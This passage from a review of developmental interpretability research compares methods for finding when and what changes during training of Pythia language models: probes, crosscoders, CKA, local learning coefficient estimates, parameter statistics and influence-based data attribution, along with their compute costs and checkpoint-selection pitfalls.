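Here $p$ is the distribution of the probe's weights after training and $q$ is a fixed distribution that favours sparse weights. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as $p$ moves away from $q$, so a complicated probe adds more to the codelength. The researchers divided each codelength by the untrained network's codelength, so the score is relative to the step-0 baseline.

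Both scores began to improve around step 1,000, and for most properties they levelled off around step 10,000. The curves were very similar across runs and sizes. The runs used different random starting parameters and different batches of text, so a particular batch near step 1,000 cannot explain the timing.

The study also fitted a statistical model to summary measures of the parameters, such as their norm and variance, and used it to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. This method needs no labels or input text. In the four smaller model sizes, the first change of state came on average between steps 2,000 and 7,000. In the 410-million-parameter model, its timing varied too much between runs to give a useful estimate.

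In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the LLC rose smoothly from step 2,000 to step 90,000, without the plateaus that marked stages in Hoogland and colleagues' small models. The estimates start too late to show when the change near step 1,000 happened. The researchers left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable after step 90,000.

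The researchers checked the LLC against another measure of complexity, the smallest number of distinct values to which they could round a model's parameters without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Models with a higher LLC needed more values, and the relation was almost linear over selected ranges of checkpoints ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). This supports the LLC estimates for large models. But both quantities rise during training, so some correlation would be expected anyway, and the researchers excluded checkpoints that did not fit the line.

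| Method | Pythia models | What changed | Training steps | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on verb agreement | 1B | Rose from chance to above 90% | 64–2,000 | 0.13–4.2 |
| Crosscoder, middle layer | 160M and 6.9B | Most features began to form and their directions turned | About 1,000 | 2.1 |
| Probes, all layers mixed | 14M–410M | Seven properties became easier to read | About 1,000–10,000 | 2.1–21 |
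| Parameter statistics | 14M–160M | First change of state | About 2,000–7,000 | 4.2–15 |
| LLC | 160M–6.9B | Rose smoothly | 2,000–90,000 | 4.2–189 |

The CKA curves in *Tending Towards Stability* show how close each layer is to its final state, but CKA gives no comparable onset. Most layers of the larger models get close to their final state within about the first fifth of training, while the smaller models take much longer.

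The agreement between accuracy, crosscoders and probes is good evidence that a lot changes in Pythia around step 1,000. It does not show which change comes first, since there is only one checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000. When He and colleagues ran a probe and a behavioural test on the same checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model, the probe succeeded first. The table could wrongly suggest that the models used grammatical information before they represented it, because accuracy on irregular plurals had improved by step 512 and the probes began to improve only around step 1,000. However, the probes tested smaller models and different properties.

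The learning rate may also affect several of these dates. Pythia's learning rate rises at the start of training, peaks and then falls. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between the spaces that successive probes use, where 0° means no change and 90° means a complete change. The angle roughly followed the learning rate and peaked around step 2,000. Ge and colleagues' feature directions turned at almost the same time, so both changes may partly reflect a period when the optimiser moved the parameters furthest. Training the same model with a longer warm-up would show whether the dates move with the learning rate.

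### From a broad scan to an intervention

These studies suggest that a researcher can start with a low-compute, label-free scan to find when the network changes, then use features or components to work out what changed. A probe can then test the resulting hypothesis, and an intervention can test whether the network uses the information the probe detects.

| Purpose | Method and model | Reported cost |
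|---|---|---|
| Find when the network changes | CKA, five Pythia models up to 2.8B | About 24 hours on one GPU to collect the activations |
| Find when the network changes | LLC, Pythia 6.9B | About 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU per checkpoint |
| Find what changed | Crosscoder, 1B models | About 6 hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints, 12 for three |
| Test a named property | Probes, Saphra and Lopez's two-layer LSTM | Days, compared with hours for SVCCA |

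The models and hardware differ, so the table gives only a rough ranking, but it does show why CKA is a more obvious choice than the LLC for a first scan of a large model. Estimating the LLC at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 540 hours, or more than three weeks, on one GPU. Crosscoders also take longer to train as checkpoints are added. At 3 to 4 hours per checkpoint, a crosscoder for 32 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model would take 96 to 128 hours, if it fitted in memory. Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties beyond 7 billion parameters.

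Scanning a training run with parameter statistics probably takes the least computation, because it does not require running the model. These statistics can also reveal a faulty run. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs in *PolyPythias* had spikes in their loss and ended with poor accuracy. Both had entered an unusual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped. But the states predicted final accuracy reliably only when they covered at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much computation.

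Probes are most useful once the earlier steps have produced a precise hypothesis. For example, a feature active on plural nouns might encode the subject's grammatical number or respond to any plural noun. A researcher could train a probe for subject number and test it on openings such as "The granddaughters of every customer", where the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. The labels should come from the sentences' grammar, not from the feature's activations, or the probe will reproduce the crosscoder's mistakes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that a probe also needs strong baselines and control tasks.

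Removing the feature then tests whether the model relies on it. If the probe succeeds but removal has no effect, the model may carry the information elsewhere or not use it. Bayazit and colleagues do not report how long their removals took, but they reduced the work by using gradient estimates to select ten candidates per task from 16,384 features.

Researchers can also intervene on the training data at a particular time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, estimate how much training on example $i$ affects the loss on example $j$ from the covariance of their losses over nearby parameter settings. Suppose that a Bayesian learner is moving between solutions $U$ and $V$, to which it gives probabilities $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. The covariance then includes the term

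$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}),$$

where $\mu$ is an example's average loss under each solution. The size of this term is greatest halfway through the transition, when $\pi=1/2$, and it is largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the solutions. A peak can therefore indicate both the time of a change and the data involved.

They tested this in a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. Training on "dog" improved the network's performance on "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, then worsened it while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. They also removed an example from training for short periods, and the loss on other examples changed most when the removal coincided with the peak in estimated influence. This test gives direct evidence about timing, which removing a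 feature from a saved checkpoint cannot provide, but it requires retraining the network for every period tested.

### What an early step can hide from later ones

The choice of checkpoints limits what every later analysis can find. In Pythia, Bayazit and colleagues analysed no checkpoint between steps 2,000 and 143,000, because accuracy had levelled off. Yet the probe scores in *PolyPythias* kept improving until about step 10,000, and most of Ge and colleagues' induction features formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A crosscoder trained on only steps 2,000 and 143,000 cannot distinguish a feature that formed at step 3,000 from one that formed at step 100,000, and it misses any feature that formed and disappeared in between.

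Spacing checkpoints evenly on a logarithmic scale reduces this problem. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints of Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model, 12 of them after step 2,000. A researcher could use such a set for the first crosscoder and then add checkpoints around the changes it reveals.

The scan can miss important changes. Bayazit and colleagues measured activation similarity only on sentences that test verb agreement, so their scan could not detect a change that affected only how the model processes computer code. CKA can miss a new property that accounts for little of the variance in activations, and several overlapping changes can produce a smooth LLC curve. If the scan shows nothing in some period, at least one checkpoint from that period is still worth analysing.

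Errors in checkpoint files can also be mistaken for findings. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that the published checkpoints of Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 load identical parameters. Every similarity measure would give a perfect score between them, and a researcher might conclude that the model had stopped changing by step 16,000. Hashing each file's parameters before the scan would reveal the duplicates, and it takes very little compute.
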